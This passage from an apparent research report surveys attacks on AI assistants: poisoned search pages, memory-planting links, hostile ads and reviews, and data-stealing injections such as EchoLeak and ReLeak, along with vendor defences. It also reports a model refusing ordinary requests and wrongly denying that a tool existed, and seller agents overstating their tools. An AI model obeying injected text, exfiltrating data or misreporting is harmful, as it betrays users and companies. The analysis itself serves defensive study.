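Claude's caution made it less useful. In a side test, the researchers asked for add-on skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Claude gave no useful answer to any of the ten requests, even when the search results were clean, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or the skills existed. GPT-5.4-mini answered sensibly from clean results, but when three planted pages recommended an invented skill, it accepted the skill all ten times and told the user how to install it.

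These success rates all apply only if the planted pages reach the top of the search results. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers have an economic advantage, because they need only a few cheap pages while the defender has to check sources for every query. That seems right for obscure questions, but on a popular subject, getting three pages into the first ten results could cost far more than writing them, and the experiment does not measure that cost.

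Defences have helped somewhat. When Chen and colleagues added a prompt telling models to scrutinise and compare their sources, the attacks' success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a detector that looks for persuasive argument in text. It caught 90–96% of attacks that researchers had optimised to win a ranking, and wrongly flagged about 1% of honest items. Its designers acknowledge that attacks without persuasive argument need a separate check that compares claims with the query and the product catalogue. A hotel's brief lie about a sea view would probably need that check.

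### Propaganda and gaps in coverage

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, disagreed with its critics in 2025 about why chatbots repeat claims from propaganda networks. One explanation is that the networks deliberately influence chatbots by publishing material for them to find. The other is that chatbots use the networks' pages when reliable outlets haven't covered a topic.

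Both explanations could be true. A network may intend to influence chatbots but succeed only on topics that few other sources cover. Its intentions alone are therefore weak evidence of its effect, and a test made up mainly of obscure claims would exaggerate its reach. A better test would compare chatbots' answers on topics that reliable outlets have covered well with their answers on topics those outlets have ignored.

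The experiments on product recommendations offer some support for each side. Germain filled a gap without a network. But Chen and colleagues found that three agreeing pages could sway some models even when genuine results appeared in the same list. A network of apparently separate sites might therefore have influence outside the gaps if its pages ranked well enough. Publishing more reliable coverage would help fill the gaps, but countering a network also requires search tools to check whether sources that agree are independent. More coverage can also backfire, if Germain is right that the BBC's article exposing his hoax helped him beat Notopoulos.

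### Links that write to an assistant's memory

A high search ranking helps a company with one set of questions, but content in an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, could affect many later answers. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to get content into this memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites and links in e-mails.

Such a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The visitor expects a summary, but in the cases Microsoft collected, the request also told the assistant to remember the company behind the page as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Some requests added marketing copy. Because the text reaches the assistant as if the user had written it, it carries more authority than the same words would on a web page.

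Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in e-mail traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct examples from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft attributes the spread to free tools and website plugins that create buttons with these links, which their makers market as a way to get more citations from AI systems.

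These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants stored the message, and its example of a finance chief who commits millions on biased advice is hypothetical. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases earlier behaviour no longer occurs. It has added protections to its Copilot assistant, including filters for known patterns, a separation between user instructions and outside content, and settings that let users view and delete memories. The separation may help least against these links, because the planted request looks like the user's own.

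A planted memory could also affect which pages an assistant finds. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use saved memories when it writes search queries, so when a vegan user asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones. A stored preference for a company might steer searches in the same way, but Microsoft does not report testing this.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

Companies have long adapted their pages to rank higher in search, which is called search engine optimisation (SEO). Doing the same for AI answers is often called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Some of this work makes accurate information easier to find, but people disagree about how far a company can go before it is manipulating the answer.

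On 15 May 2026, Google updated its spam policies to state that they also apply to AI answers in Search (PPC Land, 2026). Google says the update only clarifies rules it already enforced (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). The policies treat attempts to manipulate AI responses as spam, and sites that violate the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. They prohibit hidden text and large numbers of pages made mainly to influence rankings. They also restrict third-party content hosted mainly to benefit from the host site's ranking. In the European Economic Area, Google may rank such content separately from the host site, without the manual penalty it can apply elsewhere.

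Whether a page is manipulative depends largely on its purpose, which is not always clear from the page. A hotel may describe its quiet rooms both because travellers ask about them and because the description helps it rank. Nestaas and colleagues note that traditional SEO treats matching a page to likely searches as good practice, and that detecting manipulation may require checking whether a convincing claim is true. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for ranking manipulation, uses an AI judge to decide whether a product description is meant to influence an AI system or to describe the item to a person. One sign the judge is told to look for is exaggerated promotional claims that do not inform a buyer, which are also common in ordinary advertising.

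Marketers can reasonably defend some optimisation. Ray advises companies to put prices and specifications in plain text, state important claims early on the page and make clear which website is official. An AI tool that finds the correct price on the company's own site is less likely to take it from another site. She also warns against mass-producing pages for every possible query and against posting fake recommendations on Reddit. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* rejects instructions to AI systems, which it calls adversarial content. The companies in Microsoft's report evidently considered such instructions acceptable.

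Google disputes how well the more aggressive methods work. It tells site owners that they don't need to write specially for AI systems and that fake mentions on other websites are less useful than they may seem. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Chen and colleagues that several agreeing sources can sway a model, because Google is describing a system with ranking and spam filters, and the experiment bypassed both. Google also has an interest in discouraging these methods, and consultants have an interest in selling them.

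Self-promoting rankings are a harder case because they can mislead people without containing a false fact. Germain mentions a study that found that, for about 44% of questions about the best product or service, ChatGPT cited a list in which a company ranked itself first. A visitor to the company's website can see who wrote the list and allow for bias, but an AI answer may repeat the ranking with only a link to the source, and few people follow the links. The search tool is therefore partly responsible, and could show that the company ranked itself. ChatGPT may already be relying on such lists less. Konitzny found that product pages now account for 16.39% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves, more than list articles do.

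A company can state true facts clearly for machines to read without manipulating anyone, but a false claim or a planted instruction is manipulation even on an otherwise useful page. Search companies cannot check every claim, so in practice they have to rely partly on signs such as hidden text and mass-produced pages. Germain's article was one visible page on his own site, and nothing about its form would have identified it as manipulation.

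## Advertisements and customer reviews on trusted sites

An attacker can use an advertisement or a customer review to place text on a site that the agent already has a reason to open, such as a shop or a booking site. The text appears next to the operator's own, and the attacker doesn't need to get a page of their own into the search results. However, advertisers have to pay, and an advertising platform normally reviews what they submit. Reviewers need an account, and some sites also require them to have bought the product.

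So far, few people seem to have put instructions for AI systems in reviews, as users wrote only 1.8% of the injected texts that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. But fake reviews are an old and large business, and an agent that shops for someone can hardly avoid reading them.

### A scam page aimed at an advertisement checker

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. Clicking on the discount brought up a button to buy the glasses from another site. The page also contained hidden text meant to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind outside a laboratory.

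The text targeted the language model that checks advertisements for the platform, not a shopper's agent. Such a model has to read what the advertiser wrote, so the advertiser can try to influence its decision. If that worked, the scam could reach human shoppers through the platform's ordinary advertising, without the advertiser having to fool any other AI system.

Unit 42 says it knows of no successful attack on a deployed checker. Its evidence is the page itself, which doesn't show that any platform's checker ever read the text.

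### The AdInject experiment

*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what could happen once a hostile advertisement is on a page. In earlier experiments, the attacker could often change a website's code or knew the user's task in advance. In *AdInject*, the attacker could supply only text, images and a link, as an ordinary advertiser can, and knew nothing about the agent or its task.

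Researchers built a mock advertising server that inserted an advertisement into the pages the agents opened, using formats modelled on Google's AdSense. Its text falsely presented clicking the advertisement as necessary to finish the agent's task. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked.

The table gives the success rates on VisualWebArena, a standard set of web tasks, for three page representations.

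| Model | Text outline of the page | Outline and screenshot | Screenshot with labelled elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.9% | 66.7% | 53.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.5% | 67.1% | 39.8% |

All three models clicked least often when they had only the outline. In a second set of tasks, UI-TARS, a small model built to operate computers, clicked in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Wang and colleagues suspect it stays on task better.

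Other advertisements were much less effective in the same setting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never clicked on an ordinary coffee advertisement or on one that openly ordered the agent to abandon its task. GPT-4o clicked on a fake virus warning in 20.8% of runs, and Claude did so in 1.4%. The successful advertisement also asked for a click, but it included a false reason that fitted the agent's work. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a false reason worked better than an order on the search agents they tested.

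A user might not notice the click, because GPT-4o completed about as many of its tasks with the hostile advertisement present (45.8%) as without it (44.9%). GPT-4o still clicked in 92.6% of runs when Wang and colleagues told it not to interact with advertisements. A warning that described this trick reduced the rate to 56.9% when they put it next to the user's task, but only to 89.4% in the system message.

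Wang and colleagues argue that advertising platforms check content fairly leniently, but they didn't submit their advertisement to one. Their server also placed it for free, whereas a real advertiser has to pay for space and can't be sure that any agent will visit. The standard advertisement was a pop-up that filled about 8% of the screen, and halving its size cut GPT-4o's click rate from 94.0% to 38.0%. The researchers expect further manipulation to be easier once a click has taken the agent to the attacker's page, but they measured only the click.

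### How agents treat ordinary advertisements

Agents seem to ignore most advertisements that look like advertisements. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports that Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, did not click banners at the side of the page. Other agents in that study read a page from the top and stopped at the first element that met their needs, so they rarely reached advertisements further down.

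Some agents are also less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored". Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop and added labels to products at random. The sponsored label reduced a product's chance of being chosen by 11% to 21%, depending on the model. Sellers may still gain from advertising, because paying usually gets them a better position on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

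An agent can discount an advertisement only if it recognises it, which is harder when the advertisement arrives through a tool. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tools. A shopping service on an MCP server might return a list of products in which some links earn its operator money. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues searched public MCP servers for such advertisements and found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57% (*Ads for Agents*, 2026).

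On the 226 servers that returned advertisements during the test, only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements were explicitly labelled as sponsored. About 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the item. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination. A standard blocklist for web advertising matched only 4.5% of them.

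No independent party screens many of these advertisements either. The operators of about half of the 226 servers inserted them themselves, mostly as affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales. These are ordinary commercial arrangements, not attacks, and the links may well lead to good products. But any advertising label is only text in the model's input, which the model may not pass on to the user. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each paid item carry a standard set of fields, including the advertiser and the link's destination, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model writes.

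The count is a lower bound because it excludes about 160,000 servers that require a login. It also doesn't measure how agents respond. The experiments that measured responses used models from 2024 and 2025, so they may overstate or understate how much advertising influences today's agents.

### Expedia, TripAdvisor and the booking requirement

In 2011, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor after ticking a box declaring that they had no connection with the hotel. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. A faker on Expedia therefore had to pay for a room and use a credit card that the site could trace. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) used this difference to estimate how much faking took place, without judging whether any particular review was fake.

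Mayzlin and colleagues collected the reviews of 2,931 US hotels that appeared on both sites. The average rating was 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but this difference alone is weak evidence of fake reviews, because TripAdvisor's users may be harder to please. They therefore needed hotels that differed in how much somebody stood to gain from faking reviews. A hotel with a competitor next door is more likely to receive fake bad reviews than a hotel on its own.

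Suppose T is the share of a hotel's TripAdvisor reviews that give one or two stars, and E is the same share on Expedia. The estimate is then:

(average T − E for hotels with a neighbour) − (average T − E for hotels without one)

A "neighbour" is another hotel within half a kilometre. Subtracting E from T compares a hotel with itself, which largely removes the effect of its real quality. The second subtraction removes any general difference between the two sites' users. The remainder is an excess of bad reviews that appears only where a competitor has a motive, and only on the site where reviews are easier to fake. The researchers also adjusted for each hotel's city, age, class and type of location, in case the two sites' users had different tastes in these.

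The excess was 1.9 percentage points. It was larger when the neighbour was an independent hotel with a small owner, as the researchers had predicted. If a company with many hotels is caught faking reviews, all of its hotels can suffer, while each fake helps only one. A small owner keeps the whole gain and has less to lose. Hotels had 120 reviews on average, and a hotel beside one of these small competitors had an estimated six more fake bad reviews than a hotel with no neighbour.

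Mayzlin and colleagues found a similar pattern in positive reviews. Independent hotels with small owners had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than they would have had as chain hotels with large owners. This is weaker evidence of fraud, since TripAdvisor's users might just like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. It is much harder to explain innocently why TripAdvisor's users in particular would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, since guests usually don't know who the owner is.

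The study is good evidence that a booking requirement deters fake reviews, but it cannot show how many there were in total, because the subtraction removes any faking that was equally common at all types of hotel. It also can't separate the effect of the room's price from the effect of losing anonymity, because Expedia's rule imposed both. Either could deter a faker without anyone having to detect a lie in the text, so the rule should help an agent that reads the reviews as much as it helps a person.

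### What a fake review costs

Sellers can get around a purchase requirement by paying real customers for reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) examines this practice on Amazon. Sellers recruited reviewers in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. According to an article apparently by the same team, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the reviewer buys the product and leaves an authentic-sounding five-star review. The seller then refunds the price, taxes and fees through PayPal and sometimes adds a commission of $5–10.

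The money from the sale offsets part of the refund, so each review costs the seller roughly the product itself, Amazon's share, any taxes and fees, and the commission. For a cheap product this may not be much, and the review comes from a real account that bought the product.

He and colleagues found that buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating and number of reviews. They also used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales. Some of the buyers sold products that already had many reviews and high ratings, so an agent can't treat a long, positive record as proof that the reviews are honest.

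*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) warns that generative AI may make convincing fake reviews far cheaper to produce and harder to detect. This probably matters most on sites that accept reviews from anyone, where writing them was a large part of the work. A language model can write many reviews, but it doesn't supply the accounts or purchases that some sites require. A purchase requirement may therefore be more valuable now than it was in 2011, even though sellers can pay to get around it.

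A business that manipulates its reviews also risks being exposed. Mayzlin and colleagues describe how TripAdvisor put a red warning badge on the listing of the Clare Inn, an Irish hotel, after it emerged that an executive had solicited positive reviews. TripAdvisor also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. In 2009, the cosmetic surgery company Lifestyle Lift agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims over fake reviews of its own business.

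The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already extended its endorsement guidelines to online reviews, so that reviewers should disclose any material connection to the seller. In 2024 it adopted a rule that bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and bans buying or selling them. The rule allows civil penalties against businesses that knowingly break it. These penalties should worry an established company with a reputation and assets to protect, but they are less of a threat to a seller who can close one account and open another, or who operates where the FTC has little reach.

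### How shopping agents respond to ratings and claims

Many agents rely heavily on ratings, which makes fake ratings more useful to attackers. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models pairs of similar products in a test shop and asked them to put one from each pair in the cart. In some trials, they added a sentence to one product's page, such as a claim that the product was a bestseller. They also showed the same pairs to 30 people.

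For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by about 30 percentage points or more, and for o4 Mini the increase was 81 points. Among the people, the increase was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The added sentences shifted the people's choices by 9.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 37, or by 56 when the two products had the same rating and price.

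The user had stated no preferences, so it was sensible for the agents to pick the better-rated of two similar products. But somebody who can buy a slightly higher rating can predict how an agent will respond to it. Larger gaps in rating did not increase the effect much, so even a small improvement could be enough to change the choice.

In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues showed each agent eight products at a time, which is closer to a page of search results. They randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The table shows how often an agent would choose a product after a single change, if it would have chosen that product 10% of the time before the change.

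| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The site's operator assigns the badge, so a seller cannot add it directly but could try to earn it with fake reviews. The operator also largely controls the order of products on the page. All three models chose products in the top row more often, but the columns they chose more often differed. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain list of product data with no images.

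Sellers control their product descriptions, and they can sometimes gain market share by rewording them without saying anything false. Allouah and colleagues asked a second AI system to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. In three-quarters of the cases, the new text had no statistically significant effect. In the rest, the effect could be large, and one phone cover gained 23.6 percentage points of market share with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

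In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect of such sentences in terms of price. They gave an agent two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to the first product's description, and then raised that product's price. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the smallest percentage increase at which the agent chose the first product half the time or less.

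This measure shows differences between claims that a test at equal prices misses. In that test, six versions of the added text each got its product chosen at least 95% of the time, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, the agent would tend to choose a $120 pair of headphones over an otherwise matching $100 pair because of one sentence. A true claim about popularity is useful information, so some of this premium may be reasonable. But a seller can write a false claim just as easily, and the agents in this test could not check it.

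Users can reduce some of this influence. In tests by Cherep and colleagues, telling the agent that the user distrusted expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of such claims. The agents then relied on price and rating instead, so the instruction offers little protection against fake ratings.

### False claims and injected instructions

Most of these experiments tested whether claims could persuade agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested both false claims and injected instructions in one simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft. Its agents either shop for customers or sell for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses had honest descriptions, while others had fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or instructions addressed to the customers' agents.

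Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely resisted the false claims, but the stronger of two injected instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and injected instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two open models.

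The comparison is imperfect because the stronger instruction also included false accusations against competitors. Still, it suggests that a model's resistance to one kind of manipulation does not reliably predict its resistance to the other. In AdInject, for instance, GPT-4o ignored an open command but usually accepted a false explanation.

Every model in the simulation, including those that resisted manipulation, chose the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time. An honest seller could exploit this bias by replying quickly, which could help it more than a better price or a fake review.

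An instruction in a review can also harm people other than the shopper. In one test case in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a user asks an agent to review a product based on other customers' reviews. One of those reviews contains a false safety warning and an instruction to repeat it. The attack succeeds if the agent posts a negative review with the false warning, which harms the seller. A real customer's agent would post from a genuine account, possibly with a genuine purchase, so the site's usual requirements would not stop the review.

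That case comes from a benchmark, StakeBench. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that injected instructions succeeded between 41.67% and 68.16% of the time against the benchmark's two web agents, far above the 0.3% that Chen and colleagues measured for hidden instructions in search results. However, the two tests used different agents, tasks and wording, and an agent that has to write a review based on other reviews may be easier to mislead than one that only gives a recommendation. Some StakeBench attacks disadvantaged a competing seller but still left the shopper with an acceptable product, so the shopper would have no reason to complain.

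Images can also carry false information. In another StakeBench test, the researchers changed only a product's image, and the agent's rate of choosing it rose from 10% to 76.67%, according to Rijo. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a similar test on a released product, OpenAI's Atlas browser. The researchers altered a picture of a candy watch so that a model would see it as an Apple Watch, and Atlas recommended it as "more premium" than its competitors. Checking the listings for suspicious wording would not catch either altered image.

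Competition can produce false claims even when nobody sets out to deceive. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents sold software tools to other AI agents. The sellers' only instruction was to compete, but under every model tested, they came to overstate what their tools could do. With one model, the claims became so inflated that buyers chose by position in the list. *Toolflation* recommends that marketplaces check sellers' claims against how the tools actually perform, a stricter test than the payment, account and purchase requirements that most advertisers and reviewers face now.

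## E-mail and shared documents in workplace assistants

A workplace assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini in Google Workspace, searches an employee's mail, chats and files to answer that employee's questions. Outsiders can't use the assistant, but they can send the employee an e-mail, which the assistant may read alongside the company's confidential documents. Text injected in the e-mail can then cause the assistant to expose whatever else it has retrieved.

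### How a stranger's message joins the company's files

Suppose a finance manager asks Copilot what price to expect when a software contract comes up for renewal. Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to a company's Microsoft 365 data. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Graph returns relevant items from the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. In this case, they might include the vendor's latest e-mail, the internal budget and a chat about the most the company would pay. Copilot adds these items to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer.

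Copilot retrieves only what the manager is allowed to open. This keeps other people's private files out, but it doesn't exclude an e-mail from a stranger, because the manager is allowed to read everything in their own inbox.

The system then passes the most relevant items to the model. Many retrieval systems convert the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and select the passages closest to the question. Ravia assumes for simplicity that Copilot does something like this, since the details of its retrieval engine aren't public. In a system that ranks by closeness alone, the sender doesn't affect the ranking, so a stranger's message about contract renewals can rank as high as one from the finance director.

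A mailbox may hold only a few messages on a given subject, so an attacker's e-mail has fewer competitors than a page on the open web. However, the attacker can't see the mailbox and doesn't know what its owner will ask the assistant.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they told Microsoft about it in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their report on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

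Anyone could have sent the e-mail, from any address. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the recipient didn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything. However, the e-mail had no effect until the recipient asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the e-mail.

An attacker could not be sure that Copilot would retrieve the e-mail. Ravia notes that a message on one subject would come up for only a few questions, even if the attacker had studied the recipient's work. The researchers therefore wrote an e-mail that touched on a range of ordinary office subjects, and Copilot retrieved it when they asked about various topics. Ravia doesn't report how often this worked, so it is hard to estimate how many e-mails a real attacker would have needed.

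Once Copilot had retrieved the e-mail, anything else in the model's input could have leaked, including the conversation so far, the documents and messages Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker didn't need to know which documents existed, because the model could pick out the sensitive parts itself. When Copilot displayed its answer, the user's program automatically loaded an image, and the request for that image carried the data to the attacker.

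Microsoft's existing defences against this included a filter for injected text, a step that removed outside links from answers and a list of approved sources for images. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, describes how researchers got past all of them.

Ravia calls the underlying fault a scope violation, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. David C describes a rule that would prevent this by lowering the model's privileges to match those of the text's author. But a strict version would also prevent Copilot from answering the finance manager, who needs it to compare the vendor's e-mail with the internal budget.

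Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) describes EchoLeak as a combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, and notes that the same kind of attack had already appeared in a dozen other products. Removing any one of the three stops the theft. A workplace assistant is much less useful without private data or outside e-mail, so removing its ability to send data out usually limits it the least.

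TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and that customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. These scores measure how bad an attack could be, not whether one took place. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

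It isn't clear whether a company could have prevented the attack by changing Copilot's settings. Ravia's report concludes that no administrator setting would have stopped it. But Aim Security's Q&A, *EchoLeak*, attributes the attack to Copilot's default configuration and says companies can set Copilot to ignore external e-mail. That option may have arrived after the researchers' tests, which would explain the contradiction. On either account, a company that kept the default settings was exposed.

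Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024, in which a phishing e-mail caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Less than a year later, EchoLeak showed that an attacker could get data out without a click.

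### The shared document in ChatGPT

In August 2025, the security company Zenity demonstrated a similar attack with a document. ChatGPT had recently gained Connectors, a feature that lets it search services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a user who uploads a document from an untrusted source and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes ChatGPT search the user's Google Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. A request for an image then carries the keys to the attacker, much as in EchoLeak.

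Zenity calls this a "0click" attack too, although the user has to upload the file and ask for the summary. Because the user gives the document directly to the model, the attacker doesn't have to get the assistant to retrieve it. The attacker still has to get the user to upload the file, but people often ask ChatGPT to summarise files that somebody else wrote.

The attacker could also share the document directly to the victim's Google Drive, which can require little more than the victim's e-mail address. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) quotes a press account of an attack that begins this way, with a document that looks like an official text on company meeting policies. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that users were at risk just from having the document shared with them.

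An attack through a shared document depends on how the connector treats shared files. If it searches everything the user can open, a stranger's file appears in the same results as the user's own, and the search treats it like a company document. An e-mail normally shows that it came from an outside sender, but the model may be much less likely to treat a file called "meeting policies" as suspicious.

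Zenity Labs also warns about malicious employees, who could add hidden text to every document they can edit. Their colleagues would then upload or search these files, which they have good reason to trust. Unlike sending an e-mail, this attack requires an account inside the company, and the attacker is more likely to be caught.

OpenAI already checked the addresses of images before ChatGPT displayed them. This check blocked Zenity's first attempt, but the researchers then found a way around it. Their demonstration shows that the theft was possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone had used the method on real customers.

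### Flaws disclosed in 2026

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an e-mail. The team that found EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, did the research. As with EchoLeak, the e-mail sat unopened in the inbox until an ordinary request caused Copilot to retrieve it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The code should have had no outside connection, but the documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

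Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato says it knows of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

The verdict seems fair about delivery. More than a year after the EchoLeak fix, a stranger's e-mail could still reach the model alongside internal data and influence what it did. But three successes by specialists don't show how hard the attacks were to find or how many other attempts Microsoft's defences had stopped.

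Other flaws disclosed in 2026 required a click. In January, Microsoft fixed one in its Copilot assistant that researchers at Varonis had found. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that one click on a link in an e-mail exposed the user's name, location and details of events from their Copilot chat history. The attack continued even after the user closed the chat.

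In June, researchers disclosed SearchLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot's search tool for companies. Clicking an attacker's link could expose e-mails, stored files and one-time login codes. The link put the attacker's text in the search request, so Copilot didn't have to retrieve it from among other messages. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft had found on company websites work in a similar way. The attacker still had to persuade someone to click, as in ordinary phishing, but ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) points out that phishing filters could have trouble detecting the link because it was on a Microsoft domain.

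Checks on the sender do little to stop these attacks. E-mail systems can verify that a message comes from the domain it names, but an attacker can write from their own account. An attacker who knows only a user's e-mail address can also reach the assistant by sending a calendar invitation.

### What Google and Microsoft do about it

Google and Microsoft both use several layers of defence because they assume any one layer may fail. Microsoft (2025) described its layers in July 2025, a month after the EchoLeak report. Gavish (2026) described Google's in April 2026 in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

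| Purpose | Google Workspace | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Help the model resist injected text | Training Gemini to ignore instructions in outside content | Protective system prompts, markings on outside text |
| Detect injected text | Classifiers retrained on new attacks, models with refined instructions | Prompt Shields, a trained classifier |
| Limit what the assistant can reach | Rules on tool calls and on combining tools | Permissions, sensitivity labels on files |
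| Close ways out | Cleaning of web addresses | Blocking of known leaks through images and links |
| Ask the user | Confirmation of certain actions | Approval before, for example, an e-mail goes out |

Microsoft divides these measures into two groups. Probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, make an attack less likely to succeed. Deterministic defences are fixed rules that guarantee a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does.

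Microsoft's Spotlighting is a probabilistic defense that marks outside text. The software puts random markers around the text, inserts a symbol between its words, or encodes all of it, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Panthi and colleagues tested similar markers, but without an attacker.

A rule that blocks a way of sending data out is deterministic, but it covers only the methods its developer anticipated. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that method and looked for variants, such as certain untrusted links. EchoLeak and ReLeak both got data out of a product that already had such rules. Blocking these methods is less disruptive than removing outside e-mail, but it only works if the developer finds them all.

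User approval works best for visible actions. Copilot in Outlook can write an e-mail, but the user has to send it, which gives them a chance to notice something wrong. This also protects colleagues, because an e-mail sent by an assistant from an employee's real account would pass the usual checks for forged senders. Approval can't stop a leak through an image that loads automatically, because the user isn't asked before it loads.

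A company can reduce what an attack exposes by putting sensitivity labels on its most confidential files and preventing Copilot from summarising them. This doesn't require the company to recognise a hostile e-mail, but somebody has to label the files correctly, and employees can no longer ask Copilot about them.

Google's account mostly describes how it keeps its defences up to date. Its staff, automated tools and paid outside researchers look for new attacks, and Google adds each one they find to a catalogue. It then generates variants of these attacks to retrain its classifiers and improve their instructions. Retraining takes time, so for urgent threats Google can instead change a rule in a central policy system.

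To test a defence, Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace products with the defence on and then off. This is a sensible way to measure its effect, but Gavish doesn't publish the results. The article says training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figure for either. Its only number is a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic data, which Google uses for training and testing. Google keeps separate examples for testing, but these are variants of attacks it already knows, so even a good result might not carry over to a new kind of attack.

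Microsoft's article doesn't give success rates for Copilot either, and refers readers to a research paper for tests of Spotlighting. It mentions a public contest in which more than 800 participants wrote over 370,000 prompts to try to defeat an e-mail assistant's defences, but doesn't say how many of the prompts succeeded. A company choosing between Copilot and Gemini can learn from these two articles what kinds of defence each has, but not how well they work.

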